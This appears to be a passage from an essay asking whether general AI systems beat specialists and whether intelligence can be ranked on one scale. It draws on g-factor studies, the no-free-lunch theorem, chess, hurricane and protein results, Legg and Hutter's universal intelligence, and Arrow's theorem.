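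The true correlation may be somewhat stronger. Animals can't follow instructions, so a memory test may partly measure hunger, fear or boredom, and such noise usually lowers correlations. Motivation can also raise them, if a bold animal does better on every task because it approaches the apparatus sooner. Either way, the average correlation is positive but much lower than in people.

These studies compare animals within a species, and comparisons between species can give quite different results. In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues found that reports of tool use, social learning, the invention of new behaviour and several similar abilities tended to rise and fall together across 62 primate species. So species might differ along one main dimension even where individuals within a species barely do. Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees depends on this kind of difference between species, so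 a weak $g$ among chimpanzees wouldn't refute it.

### Language models

Language models are convenient for this kind of research because thousands of them have taken the same tests. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, language and mathematics, and found that the scores correlated positively and shared a strong general factor. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on this factor.

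Research in 2025 mostly confirmed this. In *metabench*, Alex Kipnis and colleagues used results from more than 5,000 models on six popular benchmarks. They could reconstruct the original scores with small errors from less than 3 per cent of the questions. One factor underlay the six abilities they estimated, and its correlation with the total score was 0.94.

Anson Ho and colleagues went on to put models and benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and predict a model's score as

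$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half of the marks. This is useful for comparing models that took different tests. But the formula assumes a single dimension, so the fact that it yields one number per model isn't evidence that one number is enough.

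*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI, examines what a single capability score leaves out. The largest dimension in the benchmark scores was general capability. The second separated models that were good at long tasks with software tools, but weaker at mathematics and interpreting images, from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on this second dimension, hence "Claudiness". A developer's choices can therefore favour particular abilities even when most scores rise together.

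Nobody has established why the general factor among models is so strong. Good models may have learnt something that helps with every task, or developers may be spending more money on everything at once. Newer models usually get more computing power, more text and more practice at mathematics, programming and conversation than older ones, so their scores would rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children because both increase with age.

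Many of the models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered versions of the same few originals, so 5,000 models amount to far fewer than 5,000 independent cases. Some models' training data included benchmark questions. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learnt. A more informative study would train one model further on a single skill, keep everything else the same, and measure which other scores went up.

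The psychologist's assumption that the same score reflects the same ability is also doubtful for machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike ours. The programme describes Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. He tapped out the right answers with his hoof by watching for tiny movements in people who knew when he should stop.

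### Why g can't compare a person with a chess engine

Stockfish's $g$ can't be inferred from its chess skill, even though chess skill correlates weakly with mental ability among people. A 2016 meta-analysis by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and reasoning ability. If someone's chess skill is ten standard deviations above average (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much people differ), the best guess for their reasoning ability is 2.4 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 136. Applying the same calculation to Stockfish would imply that it is highly gifted, but it can't answer any of the questions on an IQ test.

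The estimate fails because the correlation between chess skill and other abilities comes from people, who had to learn chess. Chollet points out that chess skill is not evidence of other abilities in a machine that acquired it some other way.

A factor found among people describes differences between them, so it also misses whatever all people have in common. Because nearly every child learns to speak by listening to others, this ability produces few differences in test scores and contributes little to $g$. Yet it is a large part of what separates a person from a chess engine. Yudkowsky makes the same point with birds. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how pigeons stay in the air at all. Measuring small differences in how fast pigeons fly or how tightly they turn, and extracting a general flying factor from them, wouldn't help much.

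The factor also changes with the population. A test group might consist of equal numbers of chess engines, Go engines and calculators, each scoring 1 on its own task and 0 on the other two. The correlation between any two tasks would then be −0.5, so there would be no general factor on which all three tasks load positively. Adding enough people who are fairly good at all three tasks, and enough pocket torches that are good at none, would make the correlations positive, even though the chess engines had not changed.

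## Does a specialist beat a generalist at the specialist's own task?

Stockfish's victories over people tell us little about specialisation, because people calculate so slowly that they might lose to any fast machine, specialised or general. A better test compares a specialised machine with a general one that has similar resources. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the specialised machine to win, and they base part of their argument on a theorem.

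### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose it either rains or stays dry on each of three days. A forecaster sees the weather on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday's. One forecaster always predicts that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, and another always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible records of the three days:

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
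|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |
| Rain | Rain | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Rain | Dry | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Rain | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Rain | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |

Both forecasters are right four times out of eight, and no other method can do better or worse. The eight records form four pairs, such as rain–rain–rain and rain–rain–dry, that differ only on Wednesday. The two records in a pair look identical on Tuesday evening, so any fixed method makes the same prediction for both and is right about exactly one. A forecaster who tosses a coin is also right half the time on average. The proof also works for longer records, because they pair up in the same way.

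Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learning method averages 50 per cent on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems. David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, known as a no-free-lunch theorem, in 1996. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no single method is best for every problem, and that a method outperforms others by fitting the problem it has to solve.

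That's true, but the theorem applies to specialists too, and its average gives every record the same weight. Real weather records aren't equally likely, because wet days tend to follow wet days. If Wednesday matched Tuesday, say, 70 per cent of the time, the first forecaster would be right 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The theorem even allows one system to beat another on every problem people care about, if it loses on enough problems nobody will ever meet. It does imply that every successful learner depends on some assumption about its problems. Could one assumption be good enough for weather, chess and medicine together?

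Goldblum and colleagues think that a preference for simple patterns goes a long way. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the data $x$. A very short program can print "01" a million times. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself. If $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits, then

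$$P\big(K(x) \leq n-k\big) \leq 2^{1-k}$$

With $k = 20$, fewer than two strings in a million have a program that saves at least 20 bits. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore averages almost entirely over problems with no pattern to learn, whereas the real data sets that Goldblum and colleagues examined compress well.

In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. They trained an image-recognition network on these pictures. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. That was not true of these pictures, but the network still learnt to make good predictions. They also found that untrained language models with random settings produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

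Specialised methods can still be useful under this view, but a program, rather than a person, can choose them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could try 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and pick the best scorer. That model's score on new examples would have a more than 99 per cent chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its score in the trial.

All this shows that broad learners can be good at many things, but not that they can match the best specialist at each. An image network that performs adequately on airline tables may still do worse than a method designed for tables.

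### Effort, interference and planning

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has none left for any one of them, so a system that concentrates on a few should do better. Nobody is proposing to train on infinitely many tasks, but the argument still partly applies to a system trained on ten.

Its weakness is that it ignores transfer. Suppose that a developer has a training budget $E$ and divides it equally among $n$ tasks, and that training on one task is worth a fraction $t$ as much for each of the others. The generalist's effective training on any one task is then

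$$\frac{E}{n}+t\left(E-\frac{E}{n}\right)$$

while a specialist with the same budget gets the full $E$. For a budget of 100 and ten tasks, the generalist gets 10 if nothing transfers, 55 if $t$ is one half, and 100 if everything transfers. In this simple model, transfer can close the gap but never reverse it.

The generalist can still win in two ways. It may have a bigger budget, because a model with many uses has many paying customers. With a budget of 1,000 and $t$ at one half, it gets 550 against the specialist's 100. Or the specialist may run out of useful training material. If only 20 units exist for its task, it stops at 20 however much money is left. A generalist that spends 20 on that task and its other 80 on related tasks gets 60.

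Training on several tasks can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. Training changes a network's settings in small steps. If a step of size $\eta$ reduces the error on task B, the error on task A changes by about

$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the directions in which the settings would have to move for each task's error to rise fastest. When the directions roughly agree, practice at B also improves A. When they conflict, practice at B makes A worse.

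One remedy is to route different inputs to different parts of the network, as a mixture-of-experts model does. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as a concession to their view, because the network gets its breadth from specialised parts. They allow that a system that folds both proteins and laundry might match a dedicated protein folder if it specialised internally. But this makes their position very hard to refute, because whenever a generalist wins, they can credit its specialised parts even though the system as a whole is still a generalist.

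Another argument for specialised planners is that planning in general takes a lot of computation. A planner that describes the world by $n$ yes-or-no facts faces up to $2^n$ situations, and in the worst cases planning quickly becomes intractable. A specialised planner can avoid those cases by accepting only restricted problems. This is a good argument against a planner that is guaranteed to solve every problem, but a general planner without that guarantee can give up on the worst cases too. Given a delivery route to plan, it can use the same shortcuts as a route planner if it recognises what kind of problem it has.

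People often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* against specialisation. Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that methods that exploit growing computing power keep overtaking methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but distinguish building human knowledge into a system from focusing the system on one subject. Engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, yet the system may still benefit from training on proteins alone. Chess and Go, two of Sutton's own examples, show that a narrow system can follow his lesson, since the programs that abandoned human strategy for search and learning still played only board games.

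Goldfeder and colleagues value fast learning, so they are not defending fixed skill. Their ideal is a system that produces specialists quickly, and such a system is itself a kind of generalist.

### Chess and StarCraft

The best game programs rely heavily on methods that suit games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the classic design, in which a search function looks ahead through moves and replies and an evaluation function scores the resulting positions. Deep Blue used this design. Go programs stayed at the level of strong amateurs for years, even after they began to sample lines of play instead of trying every move. AlphaGo combined sampling with neural networks and beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

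General language models normally play chess without this machinery. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models from February 2026 play one another, with 40 games for each pair. The models received the position and earlier moves as text, but had no chess software or list of legal moves. A model lost if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move.

Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, on a scale that sets the weakest model at 0. Claude Opus 4.5 got 236. By the Elo formula, Gemini would take more than 99 points from a hundred games between them, although both were their companies' flagship models. These ratings aren't on the same scale as Stockfish's, and newer models have replaced all those tested. But the huge spread suggests that general ability doesn't automatically produce chess skill.

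Other tests also put general models well below the best players, though the figures vary with the set-up. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), only one of the models, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average chess.com player, whose rating is 611. Magnus Carlsen's rating there is 2839. A later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a better result in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), finishing about level, on average, against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200. However, it had a great deal of help, because it chose from candidate moves that Stockfish supplied.

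Some hybrids make it easier to see what the general models lack. Queen is a small language model from Princeton that reads the board through a neural network taken from the chess engine Leela, then writes out a move and its reasons. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) compares its rating with that of Leela's network alone. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates a network with the general-purpose Llama design that learnt from chess data, alongside an older general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Stockfish for comparison, the estimates are:

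| System | What it has for chess | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 18 | Search and evaluation built for chess | 3553–3665 |
| Leela's network alone | A network trained on chess | 2987 |
| Queen | Leela's network and a small language model | 2697 |
| Llama design with chess data | Chess training only | 2630 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General training on text | About 1750 |
| Queen without Leela's network | Chess training, with the board described in words | 514 |

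*CHSM8* (2026) tested Queen over 200 games and rated it 2354, more than 300 points lower. The ratings are based on games against different opponents, so they are only roughly comparable.

Queen's developers replaced Leela's network with a complete written description of the board. The language model had the same information about the position, but *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) reports a drop to 514, and Novaknown adds that it lost all 32 of its games. It evidently depended on a representation of the board that Leela had learned through chess training. Queen still chose a different move from Leela's in 538 of 1,000 test positions with at least five reasonable moves.

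The Llama result also points to training, because a design that developers normally use for general language models reached grandmaster level once it had enough chess data. So the design can play good chess, but general training apparently doesn't include enough chess.

McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave general models one hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won 7 per cent of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. This was a harsh test, since the people who wrote those programs weren't limited to an hour. The best predictor of a model's overall score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents during the hour.

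### Hurricanes

Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts look like another victory for a specialist. They're better evidence for breadth, at least within one science.

Forecasters used to rely on different kinds of model for a storm's track and its intensity. Global air currents steer the storm, so coarse models of the whole atmosphere predicted the track best. Intensity depends on small-scale processes near the storm's centre, which detailed local models handled better. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a single model that predicts both. It learnt from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

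On storms from 2023 and 2024, the three-day forecasts from Google's model were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The comparisons included the European weather centre's global forecasts for track and HWRF, a specialised American hurricane model, for intensity. Ferran Alet, who leads the cyclone work, told AFP that Google has no hurricane-specific model and uses the one that forecasts everyday weather (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). The model is a specialist compared with a chatbot but a generalist compared with HWRF, which it outperformed on intensity.

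That fits the case where a specialist has too little data to train on. Five thousand storms aren't many, but the same physics governs the atmosphere on calm days, so a model can learn much of what it needs from ordinary weather.

Researchers outside Google have confirmed the advantage in tracking. Chalumeau and Renard (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared several AI models with the European centre's physics-based system. DeepMind's model had better location scores for 90 per cent of the 2025 storms evaluated, although the AI models still had weaknesses in predicting intensity. Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the European and American physics-based systems were late by a day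 or more.

The model also outperformed people. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that its track forecasts for the season up to 6 September were better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. But the forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, so the two sets of forecasts weren't independent. The forecasters also knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because an evacuation order is hard to reverse and computer models can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours.

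On intensity, DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast. The most accurate was HCCA, a program that combines the best models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. Breadth can even be a handicap in predicting intensity. Lowry reports that the European centre's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025 but was worse at intensity than a simple average of past storms. *AIFS-TC* (2026), by Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, describes a small correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds in tests on that season. The general model Claude Fable 5 designed and built the correction in a few hours.

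Adding a specialised network can also improve DeepMind's forecasts. *TC-Next* (Wang, Chen and Luo, 2026) describes a storm-forecasting network that uses satellite images and the general weather predictions from DeepMind's model. For western Pacific storms in 2025, the network's average intensity error was lower than that of DeepMind's own storm tracker at every interval from 6 to 24 hours. So the best forecast of a storm's strength may come from combining a broad model of the atmosphere with a network specialised in storms.

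### Protein structures

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 known structures for a few weeks, using 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

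AlphaFold's rivals in the contest also specialised in proteins, so its win doesn't show that specialists beat generalists. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, handles proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than tools built for particular combinations, including programs designed only to predict how drugs attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3 is still a specialist, but training on a wider range of molecules doesn't seem to have made it less accurate.

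### Programming and mathematics

OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* provides the most direct comparison of a tuned model with a general one. OpenAI took o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it further on programming. The resulting model, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's time limit. It generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. A procedure designed by OpenAI's engineers then grouped the programs by their behaviour and chose up to 50 to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions allowed for each problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

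OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the hand-designed procedure. It made about a thousand attempts at each problem, submitted 50 of them, and scored 396. The model had learnt some checking methods of its own, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of the fast one.

Tuning a model for a task can help. On the programming site Codeforces, the general model o1 had an estimated rating of 1673, its specialised version o1-ioi 2214, and the next general model, o3, 2724. Specialising added more than 500 points, and o3 gained about 500 more. Since o3 had more training than o1, much of it involving programming, this looks like the case in which the generalist wins through a bigger training budget.

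Olympiad mathematics followed a similar but more complicated course. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an unreleased general model from OpenAI each scored 35 on that year's problems, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limits.

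But the two years had different problems, and the Gemini model wasn't a pure generalist. Google had trained it further on mathematical reasoning and given it worked solutions and general advice on olympiad problems. Specialists had also improved. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems in 2025, as many as each of the two general models. It writes proofs that a computer can check, which gives them a guarantee of correctness that proofs written in English don't have.

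General models have kept improving at mathematics since then. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. The same model writes StarCraft programs, so it is general-purpose. It is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167, so the best generalist overall needn't be the best at each task. Lee compares general models only with one another, so the scores don't show how a dedicated prover of the same generation would do.

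### Medicine and finance

Companies often adapt general language models to one profession by training them further on its documents. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues tested whether this helps in medicine. They compared each medical model with the model it was made from, so both had the same size and design. They also looked for the best prompt for each model separately, because earlier comparisons could favour the medical model by using a prompt that suited it. When the models were given three worked examples before each question, the medical version was clearly better in 12 per cent of comparisons and clearly worse in 38 per cent. The rest were ties.

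The general models' training data probably already included a lot of medical text, so the extra medical training had little to add and may have displaced other things the models had learned. The test questions mostly resembled exam questions, and answering those is very different from treating patients.

In finance, the best-known case is BloombergGPT, a 2023 model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with GPT-4's. On a test that required calculations from company reports over several steps of a conversation, BloombergGPT was right 43 per cent of the time and GPT-4 about 76 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but GPT-4 very likely used far more computing power. On the simpler task of identifying the names of people and companies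 in financial documents, a small conventional program trained for that task did better than GPT-4.

All of these models are long out of date. The medical comparison is still the more useful of the two because it held size and design constant. Even then, specialising mostly did not help.

### Where specialists still lead

The type of data seems to matter. A general model receives problems in medicine, finance, programming and mathematics as text, which is mostly what it has learnt from. But weather forecasts start from global measurements of pressure, wind and temperature, and AlphaFold needs molecular structures. Translating such data into words isn't enough, as Queen's collapse to 514 shows. The model also needs enough practice with that kind of data to recognise what matters in it.

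Automatic scoring helps any system that practises with it, so having a simulator doesn't by itself decide whether a specialist beats a generalist. Chess programs can play themselves millions of times with a clear result for every game, which is a huge advantage over learning from a few thousand storms. General models have also learnt a lot from automatic feedback, because a computer can test a program or check a formal proof. Their developers have good commercial reasons to train them on programming and few to train them on chess, so their poor chess may partly reflect what customers pay for.

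Speed is a more lasting advantage. Stockfish examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer, while a language model may write pages of reasoning about a few. If both had one second per move on a laptop, the engine would win even against a general model that understood chess better. If both had a month in a data centre, the outcome would be less obvious. Anyone claiming that a specialist beats a generalist therefore has to specify how much time and computing power each side gets.

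Some specialists can't be beaten at their own task because they already do it perfectly. A generalist can at best match a calculator at multiplication or a table of solved chess endings, and it will usually use far more computation to get the same answer.

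## Can specialised and general intelligence be ranked on one scale?

A specialist that wins at its own task still does badly at other tasks, so ranking it against a generalist overall requires a rule for combining the results. For example, a specialist might score 100 at playing chess and 0 at forecasting storms, translating letters and planning journeys, while a generalist scores 40 at all four. A weighted average would put the specialist ahead only if chess carried more than 40 per cent of the weight.

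In a weighted average, a brilliant result can make up for a terrible one. A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Someone who especially admires excellence can do the opposite, and square the scores before averaging them and taking the square root. The order of the two systems depends on the rule:

| Rule | Specialist | Generalist | Leader |
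|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 25 | 40 | Generalist |
| Average, half the weight on chess | 50 | 40 | Specialist |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 40 | Generalist |
| Square root of the average square | 50 | 40 | Specialist |
| Worst score | 0 | 40 | Generalist |
| Best score | 100 | 40 | Specialist |

An average with equal weights still depends on how the tasks are divided. If we split chess into openings, middlegames and endgames, there are six tasks, and the specialist scores 100 on three of them. Its average rises from 25 to 50, which puts it ahead of the generalist, although neither system has changed.

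### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing among tasks by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to a system's actions with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

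Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. The universal intelligence of a system $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the system can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit of description halves the environment's weight.

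The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

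Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a great deal of reward in one environment, chess, but that environment has little weight because chess is fairly complicated. If the shortest description of the game took 1,000 bits, its weight would be about $10^{-301}$, and even perfect play would add almost nothing to the total.

Legg and Hutter rank a very crude learning program above Deep Blue. The program keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it repeats the action that has brought the best reward in the same situation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue can't operate.

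People might not score very highly either. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might have at least as much universal intelligence as a person. Nobody can test this directly, because no program can calculate $K$ exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

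The preference for simple environments can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. A learner may be wise to try simple explanations first when guessing which environment it is in. It doesn't follow that simple environments matter more, or that success at a trivial guessing game should count for vastly more than success at chess or medicine.

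### The same systems in another language

The length of a description depends on the programming language. A program can describe chess in a few bits if its language has a built-in command for the game. Otherwise, the program has to include the rules for how every piece moves.

Suppose a specialist earns the full reward of 1 in one 3-bit environment and nothing anywhere else. A generalist earns 0.5 in that environment and 0.5 in each of a hundred 10-bit environments. Their scores are

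$$\text{specialist} = 2^{-3} = 0.125$$

$$\text{generalist} = 0.5 \times 2^{-3} + 100 \times 0.5 \times 2^{-10} \approx 0.111$$

so the specialist is slightly ahead. Now suppose that another language needs 6 bits to describe the first environment and still needs 10 for each of the others. The specialist's score falls to about 0.016 and the generalist's to about 0.057, so the generalist has more than three times as much "universal intelligence" as the specialist. In fact a single extra bit would have been enough. At 4 bits the specialist scores 0.063 and the generalist 0.080.

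Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the language can change which of two systems ranks higher, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and reasonably simple languages.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any program, even one that does nothing, there is a language under which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. The language gives nearly all the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as a system acts exactly like the chosen program, but gives no further reward after the first deviation.

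The proof works for every program, including Stockfish. A defender of specialised computation could therefore find a version of the universal measure on which Stockfish scores close to the maximum, but on another version a program that does nothing scores just as well. Leike and Hutter, who call the measure "entirely subjective", also show that the theoretical system with the highest possible score in one language can score close to zero in another.

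These languages are extremely artificial. In Leike and Hutter's construction, translating the rigged language into an ordinary one requires a description of the favoured program itself, so a language that favours Stockfish would have Stockfish built into it. We could exclude such languages by accepting only those with a short translation into some standard language. But someone would have to choose the standard, and Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to identify a uniquely natural one failed.

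So the result weakens lopsided comparisons less than close ones. Deep Blue would rank above a versatile learner only under a very strange language. When two systems are nearly level, as in the example with the 3-bit environment, their order may differ between two ordinary languages.

### Savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the problem goes beyond the choice of language. Anyone who wants a single score for general intelligence has to list the types of task, weight them, measure performance on each and choose a formula to combine the results. They accept that the formula could be sophisticated, for example by giving a low total to any system that is incompetent at something important. But suppose "Model X" gives a machine an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y", about as plausible, that gives a very different figure.

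Using humans as the standard doesn't solve this, in their view, because it favours whatever humans happen to be good at. They ask why apes shouldn't be the standard instead. Humans also fail in most environments, including the deep sea, the Earth's crust and interstellar space. Faulting a self-driving car for playing chess badly may be as unfair as faulting humans for echolocating worse than dolphins.

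They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's work, which uses the term "savant systems" for machines that far exceed people in some respects and fall far short in others. Schneider's examples are chatbots, which can do many more kinds of task than a chess program but still lack some abilities that ordinary adults have. GPT-6 Astra, which is excellent at mathematics but writes poor StarCraft programs, is a newer example.

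Schneider warns that anyone who expects machines to become humanlike before they become superhuman may not notice when they become superhuman. Even if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a machine could pass the human level with a completely different set of strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a scale is well defined.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is convincing for savant systems. If a system proves new theorems but makes mistakes no child would make, reasonable people can weight those facts differently and reach opposite conclusions. The argument is much less convincing when comparing Stockfish with an ordinary adult. Model X and Model Y may differ on how far apart the two are, but it's hard to think of a plausible Model Y that ranks Stockfish higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure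 of narrowness. They object to defining general intelligence as success at the tasks people favour.

### Counting wins

Perhaps we could avoid weights and scores altogether by asking which system wins at more tasks. In the example with four tasks, the generalist beats the specialist by three tasks to one. This seems fair, but it can fail as soon as there is a third system. Suppose that three systems get these scores:

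| System | Chess | Storm forecasts | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 60 |

Suppose three systems are compared on chess, storm forecasting and translation, and one ranks above another if it does better on at least two of the three. A beats B at chess and storm forecasting, B beats C at chess and translation, and C beats A at storm forecasting and translation. A therefore ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, so no system is at the top.

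This is an old problem from the theory of voting, with tasks in place of voters. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it isn't just a fault of counting wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out his conditions, which for machines and tasks amount to the following:

- The rule works whatever the results on the separate tasks are.
- If one system beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
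- The order of two systems depends only on how those two perform, and not on any third system.
- No single task settles the order of every pair that it separates.

Suppose the rule may use only the order of the systems on each task, not the size of the gaps between them. Arrow's theorem then implies that, with three or more systems, no such rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a complete ranking without cycles.

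Ranking every system by chess alone gives a consistent order and breaks only the last condition. Arrow used the word "dictator" for a voter who alone decides the ranking. Anyone who ranks Stockfish above all people because it plays better chess is letting chess decide the ranking in the same way.

### Vague rankings

The philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply Arrow's theorem to words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several qualities. People use these words successfully, so D'Ambrosio and Hedden don't conclude that they are incoherent. They think one of the best ways to avoid the theorem's impossibility result is to use more information than the ranking on each task. A weighted average does this because it counts a lead of 60 points as bigger than a lead of 10.

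That requires points on different tasks to be comparable, so that a gain of 10 at chess equals a gain of 10 at translation. This was only an assumption in the four-task example. Real scores use different kinds of scale. Elo ratings have no natural zero, since adding 1,000 to everyone's rating changes none of the predicted results. The error in a storm's predicted path does have a natural zero, because a perfect forecast misses by no distance. Judges may only be able to rank translations from best to worst.

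A geometric mean can combine scores in different units as long as every score has a natural zero and none is negative. Changing from miles to kilometres multiplies every system's result on that task by the same number, so the order stays the same. This doesn't work for Elo ratings, which have no natural zero, or for ranks such as "second best", which can't be multiplied. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, by Hedden and Jacob Nebel, discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that some plausible conditions for combining different kinds of scale contradict one another.

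Even with comparable scores, many weightings remain acceptable, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden infer that comparisons such as "healthier than" are often vague. Suppose Bill has strong muscles and a mediocre heart, and Suzy has weaker muscles. Bill is healthier if Suzy's heart is very bad, and Suzy is healthier if her heart is superb. The answer changes somewhere in between, but at no obvious point.

Their account still allows many definite answers. A comparison is definitely true if it holds under every acceptable way of combining the qualities. In the four-task example, the generalist is definitely ahead if the acceptable weights for chess range from 10 to 30 per cent, but the order is indeterminate if they range from 30 to 50 per cent.

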